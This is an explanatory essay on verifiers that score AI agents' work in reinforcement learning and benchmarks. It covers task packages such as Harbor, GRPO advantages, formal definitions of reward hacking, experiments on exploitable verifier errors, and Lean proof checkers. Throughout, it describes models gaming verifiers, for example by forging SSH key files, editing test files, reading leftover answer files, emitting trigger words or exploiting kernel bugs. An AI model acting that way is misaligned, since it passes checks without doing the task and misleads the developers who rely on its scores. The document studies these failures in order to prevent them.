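# Verifiers in reinforcement learning and benchmarks: one reward-design problem

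## How one task package serves both training and testing

Large language models now write software, operate other programs and carry out research over many steps. Their developers need to know whether an attempt at a task succeeded, but there are far too many attempts to check by hand, so they automate the check with a verifier. A verifier turns the result of an attempt into a score, often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Most verifiers are ordinary programs, but some are language models or a mixture of code and model.

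Developers use these scores mainly in two ways. They average them over many tasks to get a benchmark result, like those companies publish when they release a model. They also use them in training, which changes the model so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Often the same files serve both purposes, so any flaw in the verifier affects both.

### One task from instruction to score

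Harbor is a framework for running AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) and for packaging the tasks they attempt. Its *Tutorial* builds a small task with all the usual parts. The instruction, two sentences long, is to generate an SSH key pair (two matching files, one secret and one public, that let a user log in to another computer) under two given file names and without password protection. A second file describes the sandbox, a fresh Linux system in its own container with the key-generating software already installed.

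The model receives the instruction and a terminal, then runs commands and reads their output until it judges the task complete. One command is enough to solve this task. The package includes that command as a reference solution, which the developer runs first to confirm that the task is solvable. When the model stops, the container should hold two new files. The verifier runs three short tests on this final state to check that both files exist, that their access permissions have the expected values, and that the public file begins with "ssh-rsa" and contains at least two words. A script then writes 1 to a reward file if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise.

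Grading does not depend on the model's own account of its work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

The three tests don't fully match the instruction, though this does no harm in a tutorial. None of them tries the key or checks for a password. A model could type a few random words into the private key file and "ssh-rsa hello" into the public one, set the permissions, and score 1 without producing a key. A real key with a password would also score 1, although the instruction explicitly rules out a password. Conversely, a model that makes a good key and then restricts the public file to its owner scores 0, although the instruction contains no rule about permissions.

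The forged key would be a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. People do the same when their targets are badly chosen. A call-centre worker paid a bonus for calls finished per hour can raise that number by hanging up on anyone with a difficult problem.

A task is an instruction together with the verifier that scores the result. The harness is everything the model acts through: the tools, the sandbox, and the loop that passes on the model's commands and returns the output. An environment packages tasks, harness and verifier so that a developer can run a model and score it. A benchmark is an environment that developers use to measure models rather than train them. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, say the terminology is not fully standardised and the line between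 "environment" and "task" is somewhat fuzzy. In older reinforcement learning theory, the environment also includes the rules for how actions change the world, and a task is just one starting position. Many engineers write "grader" instead of "verifier".

### What happens to the score

When task packages serve as a benchmark, the score is the share of attempts that pass. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used test of command-line agents, has 89 hand-made tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each consists of an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. In *Harbor RL*, the company Thinking Machines Lab reports that it ran the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6 on these tasks and 14 attempts passed, or 15.7%. This score reflects both the model and its harness. Of the 75 attempts that did not pass, 44 stopped because the conversation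 outgrew the set-up's limited text window, and some of them might have passed with a less restrictive harness.

Since a model's behaviour varies from run to run, evaluators often have it attempt each task several times. They can report the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) or the chance that all k do (pass^k). The two measures diverge quickly as k grows. In an example from Anthropic, an agent with a 75% chance of succeeding on each attempt has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

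Training on the score is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) defines it for agents. Given a task $x$, the model produces a trajectory $\tau$, an alternating record of actions and observations. A verifier assigns the finished trajectory a reward $R(x,\tau)$ of 0 or 1, and training adjusts the model to raise the expected reward across tasks. Earlier methods took the reward from a second model trained to predict human preferences, which RLVR replaces with a check on the result.

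Developers usually convert a score into a change to the model by comparing it with the scores of other attempts at the same task. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) describes such group-relative methods as dominant in RLVR. In the original version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts one task several times, and each attempt receives an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation: $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$. For example, a model might make four attempts at the key-pair task. In the first it runs the key generator properly, in the second it puts the files in the wrong folder, in the third it forges the two files, and in the fourth it gives up. The rewards are (1, 0, 1, 0). Their average and standard deviation are both one half, so the advantages are (1, −1, 1, −1), a case that *Probe with Participation Trophies*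 (2026) also works through. The update then makes all the text the model generated in the first and third attempts more likely and all the text in the other two less likely, so it reinforces the forgery exactly as much as the honest solution. If the forgery had been the only attempt to pass, its advantage would have been about 1.73, and the update would have reinforced it more strongly. If all four attempts had scored the same, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group, which is why developers look for tasks that a model passes only some of the time.

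Group-relative training therefore needs nothing more from the verifier than a benchmark does. It needs more attempts per task, but both uses group attempts by task. In Prime Intellect's software, according to its guide *Environments*, an evaluation computes pass@k from each group, and a training run computes advantages from it.

### Kinds of verifier

Matching the answer is the simplest method, but it is easy to get wrong. In the introductory example of the same Prime Intellect guide, the question is "What is 2+2?" and a reply gets full marks if it contains the character 4 anywhere. A reply of "14" passes, and so does a list of every number up to a hundred. Strict matching prevents this but can reject correct answers written in a different form. Anthropic found that CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…".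 After researchers fixed this and other faults and loosened the harness, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. For mathematics, developers can use software that tests whether two expressions are equivalent, so that one half and 0.5 count as the same answer.

For code, the natural verifier is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the new code and compare its behaviour with what the developer expects. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from Python projects, a fix passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that used to succeed still do. However, passing the tests is weak evidence of good code. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests while some reflect better engineering decisions than others.

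Checking the final state suits tasks that change a system, as with the key pair. WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, includes shopping tasks, and its verifier checks the shop's own records for the order, so a confirmation page alone is not enough to pass.

Some tasks, such as handling an angry customer, have no result that a program can look up. To judge how well the agent did, developers use a second language model, usually with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria whose total is the score. A sample rubric from Anthropic for a refund request includes whether the agent showed empathy and whether it explained the resolution clearly. Model judges can grade free-form answers, but they cost more than code, their verdicts vary from run to run, and developers have to calibrate them against human experts. The final score may still come from a string match. In Prime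 Intellect's example, the attempt scores 1 if the judge's reply contains "yes".

Proof checkers are among the strictest verifiers. They are programs that accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses tools of this kind to supply the training reward. A false proof is very unlikely to pass a proof checker, but a valid proof of a badly stated theorem will pass, so the main risk is an error in the theorem statement.

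Many tasks combine several kinds of verifier. A developer can require every check to pass, or add up weighted scores and set a threshold. Papers on RLVR tend to reserve the term for deterministic verifiers such as tests and proof checkers, but laboratories also train on scores from rubric judges, and the update works the same way whatever produced the score.

### The shared package in real software

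The clearest example of one package with two uses is the verifiers library. William Brown created it, it was first released in January 2025, and Prime Intellect, a company that builds open infrastructure for training models, now maintains it. According to Prime Intellect's *Verifiers*, the library's own description, an environment contains a dataset of tasks, a harness, and a reward function or rubric, and developers use the same package for evaluations and for training with the company's program, prime-rl. A developer writes the scoring function once. The evaluation command reports its results, and prime-rl uses them as rewards for GRPO or another available algorithm.

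In July 2026 Prime Intellect previewed a rewritten core for the library, described in its *verifiers v1*. An environment now has three separable layers: a taskset (the data, the task-specific tools and the scoring), a harness (the program that attempts the task), and a runtime (the place where everything executes). Any taskset can run under any compatible harness. The verifier belongs to the taskset, so it stays the same when a developer swaps a bare model for a full coding agent, or an evaluation for a training run. Bringing Terminal-Bench 2.0 into the library takes a few lines of code, because the Harbor files already include the scoring. The library is still changing fast. Brown (2026), in *verifiers 0.4.1*, lists that version as a beta released on 3 November 2026, with dozens of development builds in the three weeks after it.

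In August 2025, Prime Intellect opened the Hub, a public collection of task packages, which it announced in *Environments Hub* (2025). The company said it was worried that start-ups were building environments and selling them exclusively to a few large laboratories, which would leave open models further behind. Two months later, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reported more than 400 contributed environments and evaluations. By February 2026, the Hub held over 1,000 from more than 250 creators and had more than 100,000 downloads, according to Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026).

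These are the company's own counts, and they don't measure how many of the packages are good. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, from July 2026, describes the company's main collection, which has 23 tasksets with about 365,000 tasks. About 198,000 are in software engineering, 137,600 in web and literature search, and 28,600 at the command line. Corpora built for training, such as SWE-smith with its 83,519 tasks, share a programming interface with SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which are benchmarks for ranking models.

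Other companies' tools work similarly. In Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, the trainer runs a Harbor task's verifier once after each attempt and passes the resulting number to GRPO as the reward. Thinking Machines Lab supplies one script that trains a model on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and another that evaluates a model on them. The file format doesn't prevent a developer from training a model on the tasks and then evaluating it on them, so whether a package is a benchmark depends on how people use it.

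### How laboratories use environments

Most of this activity happens out of public view, so the interviews by Barber and Denain are useful. They spoke with nine people at environment start-ups, newer laboratories and frontier laboratories, and received written answers from nine more. Their interviewees described three uses: reinforcement learning, benchmarking, and collecting successful attempts as examples for a model to imitate. Reinforcement learning was by far the most common, and an employee of one start-up estimated that it was perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as benchmarking.

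That ratio is one person's impression of what customers request from one supplier. It leaves out what laboratories build for themselves, and companies that sell environments cannot always see what buyers do with them. The direction is still plausible, given the money involved. Interviewees mostly put the price per task between $200 and $2,000. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that computing costs about $2,400 per task in a training run, so a bad task can waste more money than it cost to buy.

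The interviewees consistently ranked robustness to reward hacking as the most important quality of a good environment. One called it "the minimum". Another said that soundness matters most, meaning that a high reward must imply a solved task. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a bug may search for a published solution, or look through the project's later history, where a human programmer has already fixed it. Attempts to block these shortcuts seldom work the first time, and one founder spoke of "many many iterations".

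The group-relative update gives a good reason for that ranking. An attempt that passes the verifier by cheating inflates a benchmark score by one task, but if one of several attempts in training happens to pass this way, the update reinforces it, and the next group is likely to contain more like it. Prime Intellect reports reward hacking in its own training runs and attributes the risk to an agent sharing a sandbox with the files used to score it. The agent might edit a test file, for example, or read a leftover file that reveals the expected answer. Barber and Denain note that models had become better at refraining from such tricks over the preceding year, but their interviewees still ranked robustness first.

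## The difference between a correlated proxy and a robust verifier

Suppose a developer checks a few hundred ordinary attempts at the key-pair task and finds that nearly every pass came with a working key. This is good evidence about ordinary attempts. But a model that is trying to make a key seldom types random words into two files, so the sample probably contains no forgeries, and the developer learns nothing about how the verifier would score one. Training then shifts the model towards whatever passes, including forgeries.

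A verifier is sound if it never passes a failed attempt, and complete if it never rejects a successful one. Few verifiers are perfectly sound and complete, so researchers measure a false-positive rate, $\rho^+ = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{failure})$, and a false-negative rate, $\rho^- = P(\text{rejection} \mid \text{success})$. Both rates are averages over some population of attempts, so they depend on both the verifier and the model. For example, the three tests have a false-positive rate of zero for a model whose only mistake is to put the key in the wrong folder, but a rate of one for a model that forges every key.

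Correlation has the same limitation. Let $V$ be the verdict (1 for a pass), $S$ the outcome (1 for success), and $\pi_0$ a reference policy, where a policy is a model regarded as a probability distribution over responses. The verifier is a correlated proxy relative to $\pi_0$ if $V$ and $S$ have a positive correlation across the attempts that $\pi_0$ makes. Robustness is a condition on every policy in the set $\Pi$ that the optimiser can reach:

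$$P_\pi(S=1 \mid V=1) \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

If training can concentrate a model on any single response, one reachable false pass breaks this condition, even if that response was rare at the start. A robust verifier must therefore be sound on every response the optimiser can find. Robustness also depends on the optimisation pressure, since picking the best of four attempts reaches far fewer behaviours than thousands of training steps. The condition doesn't cover completeness, but false negatives also affect how much a model gains by cheating, as the worked example below shows.

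The problem is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The name comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart.

### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy under a proxy and under the true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

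$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no improvement in it can ever reduce the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, so this proxy is unhackable. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which are together worth twice as much.

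Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can randomize its actions. Cleaning only the attic every day earns 1 a day on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten earns an average of 0.9 a day on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Switching from the second plan to the first would raise the proxy but nearly halve the true reward.

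Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of policies that has volume, meaning that a policy's probabilities can vary slightly in every direction. Two non-constant reward functions on such a set are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and unless two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some change raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, because that set has volume too. Language models choose among responses with probabilities that training adjusts continuously, so the result applies to any imperfect score used to train them.

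This definition is arguably too strict, as its authors acknowledge, because it counts a behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true reward as evidence of hackability even if training would never come across it. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Showing that a proxy is hackable also doesn't establish that hacking will happen, or how much optimisation it would take.

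Gao and colleagues studied that second question in 2022 for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on human preferences supplies the score. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for the truth and optimised against weaker ones. As optimisation continued, the weaker model's score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues fitted scaling laws to these curves, so a developer could estimate how far to optimise against a given proxy before the true score starts to fall.

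Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later proposed a definition that fits such curves better than Skalse's. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward for some distribution of behaviour they have in mind. A proxy $\tilde R$ is $r$-correlated with the true reward $R$, relative to a base policy $\pi_0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

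where the average runs over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation over the same visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for $\tilde R$ does worse than the base policy on the true reward, $J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_0,R)$. The correlation requirement excludes silly cases, such as optimising the negative of the true reward and then calling the poor result a hack.

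One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed correlates with short commutes when everyone drives normally. A policy trained only on average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward, the negative of total commuting time, fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

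They also prove a lower bound on the true reward. Let $G$ be the new policy's gain over the base policy on the true reward and $\tilde G$ its gain on the proxy, each divided by the matching $\sigma$. Then

$$G \ge \frac{\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's, and it is large when the new policy often does things that the base policy almost never did. A gain on the proxy guarantees a true gain only while it exceeds the penalty for that movement, which is smaller when the correlation is higher. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a $\chi^2$ penalty during training. In the traffic simulator this brought the true reward to −1,150, better than the base policy's. In an RLHF experiment modelled on Gao's, the true score was 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 after unpenalised training, 16.81 with the usual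 KL penalty (another measure of distance from the base policy) and 16.94 with the $\chi^2$ penalty. They omitted a comparison run trained on the "true" reward model because they found that enough optimisation could hack that model too.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse's. The definition is probably too lenient for a benchmark or a training run. If a model's success rate climbs from 30% to 99% and then falls to 31%, the model has not hacked its reward under this definition, because 31% is still above the starting point.

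### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

In *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) find that whether RLVR's tests and answer checks prevent reward hacking depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to cause the error. Many researchers had hoped that these checks would end reward hacking.

An error is random if, once it is settled whether the attempt succeeded, nothing else about the task or the response affects the chance of a wrong verdict. The expected verdict is then

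$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,S$$

Group-relative training subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves a signal scaled by $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. (This $J$ is unrelated to the expected rewards above.) A verifier that passes 2% of failures and rejects 10% of successes has $J = 0.88$. As long as $J$ is positive, a policy with more successes always has a higher expected score, so the verifier ranks policies in the order of their true success rates. A verifier with purely random errors and positive $J$ is therefore unhackable, even in Skalse's strict sense. If $J$ is zero, the verdicts carry no information, and if it is negative, training pushes the model towards failure.

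Experimental results mostly match the formula. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark even though the researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed, where the formula predicts only slower learning. Another study found that false positives do more damage than false negatives at the same $J$, so $J$ doesn't fully predict the damage.

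A systematic error depends on some feature of the response or task, such as a format or keyword, so its rate can change during training as the model learns to produce or avoid that feature. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Some systematic errors never become exploitable. In a well-known set of programming tasks, leaky tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on other problems barely changed, and false passes did not become more common over 800 steps. Wrong answer keys can also be systematic. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes them from faults in the checking program, which it describes as easier to fix. When wrong keys come from the model's own typical mistakes, accuracy falls steadily as the share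 of wrong keys grows, but without the sudden collapse that exploitable errors can cause.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared these kinds of error directly. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer, and added one flaw at a time to an otherwise perfect verifier. Random errors at moderate rates slowed training but hardly changed the models' final performance. A verifier that rejected correct answers in one common format had a similar effect, because the model stopped using that format and then learned normally.

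False positives caused more trouble. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every attempt then passed, so the attempts in each group had the same score and training stalled at a mediocre level. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word but still did most of the arithmetic correctly, ending at 64.3% accuracy. When the trigger word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up its output, ending at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier.

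Both triggers were single words, and counting errors on the untrained model would not have predicted such different results. Egashira and colleagues found that total collapse can occur even when the false-positive rate starts very low. A rare trigger is still dangerous if responses that contain it score well above the others. A trigger that worked only half the time went unused, presumably because it offered too small an advantage over actually doing the arithmetic.

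These are clean experiments on small models and one kind of task. In Gupta and Joshi's synthesis, 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family, and no training study yet covers the long agent tasks that companies now buy. The general pattern seems well supported, but the numbers may differ for other models and tasks.

### A worked example

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how a highly correlated verifier can fail. A model's attempts at some type of task fall into three groups. In 30% of attempts, the model works honestly and gets the task right, and the verifier passes 90% of these. In 69.9%, it works honestly but gets the task wrong, and the verifier passes 2% of these. In the remaining 0.1%, it uses an exploit that always passes without doing the task.

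This is a good verifier by the usual standards. About 28.5% of attempts pass, about 95% of those passes are real successes, and the correlation between passing and succeeding is about 0.89. A developer who checked a hundred passes by hand would find about five false ones, mostly ordinary mistakes rather than exploits.

Now train the model with a KL penalty, the usual way of keeping it near its starting point. If strategy $i$ has share $\pi_i$, starting share $\pi_{0,i}$ and expected score $s_i$, training maximises

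$$\sum_i \pi_i s_i - \beta \sum_i \pi_i \log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{0,i}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, $s_i - \beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_{0,i})$ has the same value for every strategy, because otherwise moving some probability from one strategy to another would still help. Solving for the shares gives

$$\pi_i \propto \pi_{0,i}\, e^{\eta s_i}, \qquad \eta = 1/\beta$$

so each strategy's share grows exponentially with its score, and $\eta$ measures the optimisation pressure.

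| $\eta$ | Exploit | Honest and right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30.0% | 0.285 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.901 |
| 30 | 6.3% | 93.7% | 0.906 |
| 57 | 50% | 50% | 0.950 |
| 100 | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0.999 |

Moderate pressure nearly eliminates wrong answers, and true success peaks at 99.1% when $\eta$ is about 9. After that, few wrong answers remain, so the score rises mainly by replacing honest solutions, which pass 90% of the time, with the exploit, which always passes. The ratio of exploits to honest successes is $e^{0.1\eta}/300$, which reaches 1 at $\eta = 10\ln 300 \approx 57$. The score rises throughout the table, as it did in Gao's experiments, so someone watching only the score would think training was still going well.

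This verifier was hackable from the start by Skalse's definition, but by Laidlaw's, hacking begins only at an $\eta$ of about 66, where success drops below its initial 30%. Laidlaw's bound also shows that a high correlation gives little protection once a model has moved far from its starting point. The score, averaged over many verdicts on each strategy, has a correlation of 0.997 with success. As $\eta$ rises from 10 to 100, however, $\chi^2$ rises from about 2.4 to 972, and the success rate the bound guarantees falls from 94.7% to 1.3%. The true success rate at $\eta = 100$ is almost exactly the same 1.3%.

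The result depends heavily on the verifier's false negatives. If honest solutions always passed, they would score 1, the same as the exploit, so both shares would grow by the same factor. The exploit would stay at one attempt for every 300 honest successes, however strong the pressure. Fixing false negatives can therefore reduce hacking even if the exploit still works.

How common the exploit becomes also depends on how hard the task is. If the model's honest success rate started at 0.01% instead of 30%, the exploit would be ten times as common as honest success before training began, and at $\eta = 10$ it would make up about 92% of attempts. Gupta and Joshi note a similar pattern in real training, where hacking that fails at first returns most readily when legitimate reward is scarce.

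The result depends heavily on the assumption that the model cannot choose which of its correct answers the verifier misreads. That is reasonable for a judge whose verdict varies from run to run, or for a test that sometimes times out. But if the verifier rejects a particular format, the model can switch formats, as it did in Egashira's experiment. Honest successes that always pass then make up 27% of attempts, and those that never pass make up 3%. The ratio stays at one exploit for every 270 honest successes that pass. The result also assumes that the model cannot learn which wrong answers pass. If it could, those answers would amount to another exploit, about 14 times as common at the start as the original.

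### Why the training record cannot reveal false passes

Perfect completeness would not make an unsound verifier safe. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a verifier that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let $p$ be the share of responses that pass and $q$ the share of passes that are hacks, so that true success is $p(1-q)$. Success falls while the reward rises whenever

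$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training. The left side is the success lost as passes shift towards hacks, and the right side is the success gained because more responses pass.

In the worked example, training could adjust each strategy separately. A real model's responses share parameters, so reinforcing one response also changes the probability of others. Moya and colleagues derive two forces that move $q$, hack bias and leakage. Hack bias grows with $q$ because hacks contribute more to each update when they make up more of the passes. Leakage arises when the change that makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones also makes hacks more likely than correct ones, as might happen if a confident, polished style led to both. Leakage can also be negative and counteract hacking. If correct responses, hacks and rejected responses were just three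 options with a separate parameter each, the two forces would add up to $2q-1$, and the hacked share would grow only if hacks already made up more than half of the passes. With shared parameters, the hacked share can grow even when hacks make up less than half.

They also show that a developer can't detect the problem from the training record alone, however complete. Imagine two worlds with the same verifier, model and random choices. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other some are hacks. Since the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, the two training runs produce identical numbers, and no monitor that sees only those numbers can distinguish them. For the same reason, no automatic correction based on the record is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct responses.

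This worst-case result assumes that the monitor has no information about correctness beyond the verdicts. A developer who reads transcripts can often recognise a forged key immediately, but reading them adds new information about correctness, and the theorem implies that some such information is necessary. Moya and colleagues use audits, which reveal whether particular accepted responses were correct, and in their experiments partial auditing reduced hacks and increased correctness. A correlation measured before training can't substitute for these audits, because it describes a population of responses that training replaces.

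### Proof checkers

A verifier that is sound for every possible response would need no audits, and proof checkers come closest to this. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, generally by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the most prominent language for such proofs, a relatively small program called the kernel does the checking. If the kernel is sound, any proof it accepts establishes the formal statement, regardless of which base policy produced the proof or how many bad proofs a model submitted first, even a million.

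The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

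They checked that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is that exact statement, and that the proof is valid. For the third check, they wrote a separate file containing only the statement, and two independent tools compared it with what Alpöge had proved. For the fourth, they ran several checkers, written in different programming languages, on an inert export of the proof. Malicious code in the original files therefore could not influence the checkers, as it might in a shared sandbox.

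The mathematician Andrew Sutherland's log also illustrates the difference between soundness and completeness. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that a checker called con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. Older versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron declined the same proof because they did not support one of its constructions. Another checker stopped at its default step limit on five of the 175,187 modules, and passed them after Sutherland raised the limit. These failures of completeness wasted some time but did not cause a false theorem to be accepted.

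Soundness can also fail, because the kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. The kernel's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a minimal version of the bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, points out that many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs, and doubts that independent checkers help much, knowing of no case where one caught an error that a kernel had missed.

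Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory is inconsistent. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not in the compiler and runtime used to build it, which is why con-ron implements the same algorithm in a different language. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding kernel bugs in 2026, but has not yet seen an agent exploit one without being asked to. That is encouraging, though a long training run that rewarded accepted proofs would search much harder for such bugs than these agents have.

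Even with a perfect checker, people still have to do the first of the four checks, which is to read the formal statement and confirm that it means what everyone thinks it means. For the Riemann hypothesis this was unusually easy. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, defines it in one line: for every complex number $s$ with $\zeta(s)=0$, if $s$ is not one of $-2, -4, -6, \ldots$ and $s \neq 1$, then the real part of $s$ is $1/2$. (The condition $s \neq 1$ is there because the ordinary zeta function has no value at 1, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.) Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib, 16 months before the proof. Experts had also vetted Mathlib's version, so whoever searched for the proof could not make the problem easier by changing the statement.

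A small slip in a formal statement can change its meaning. A blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), includes a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that $a^n+b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3, but in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. An expert would notice this quickly, but other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom announced it had proved the classification of finite simple groups. The formal statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the post's author has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked them all. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never said that it did.

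*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying text. If so, the mismatch doesn't undermine the formal theorem, which Lean checked, but the check is no evidence for the written argument.

The risk is greatest when a model writes the formal statement as well as the proof. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates its answers into Lean before proving them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, even though every one had passed a proof checker.

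## The argument that training and evaluation need the same verifier

A badly stated theorem causes the same trouble whether a laboratory rewards a model for proving it or a benchmark counts the proof. Many people who build environments think this is true of tasks in general, so that a good verifier for one use is a good verifier for the other. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. A reward of 1 and a pass on a benchmark both mean that a model did the task.
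2. People optimise any score they act on, whether by training, by repeated sampling, by tuning prompts and harnesses, or by choosing between models.
3. A score that merely correlates with success loses its meaning under that pressure.
4. So a benchmark needs the same robustness as a reward.
5. So a verifier that is good enough for one use is good enough for the other.

Advocates mostly state the conclusion and leave the steps implicit.

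### Who makes the argument

William Brown, who created the verifiers library and leads applied research at Prime Intellect, makes this argument most directly. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, a podcast from February 2026, he calls an evaluation "a type of environment that's used for measuring performance but not training on". The interviewer, Sonya Huang, had objected that an environment is a world whose state changes as an agent acts, whereas an evaluation is a set of questions with right answers. Brown replied that many evaluations looked like that a year or two earlier, but that tests of agents now have complicated state too. Even the old reinforcement learning games had a goal and a way to measure progress towards it.

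Brown's reasons are largely practical. Companies that build agents already have systems for checking whether a new prompt helps or a cheaper model would do, and these systems are most of what reinforcement learning requires. In a later talk, *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026) lists other uses for the same package, such as generating synthetic data, optimising prompts and comparing harnesses. Prime Intellect's documentation describes training environments and agent evaluations as "basically the same thing".

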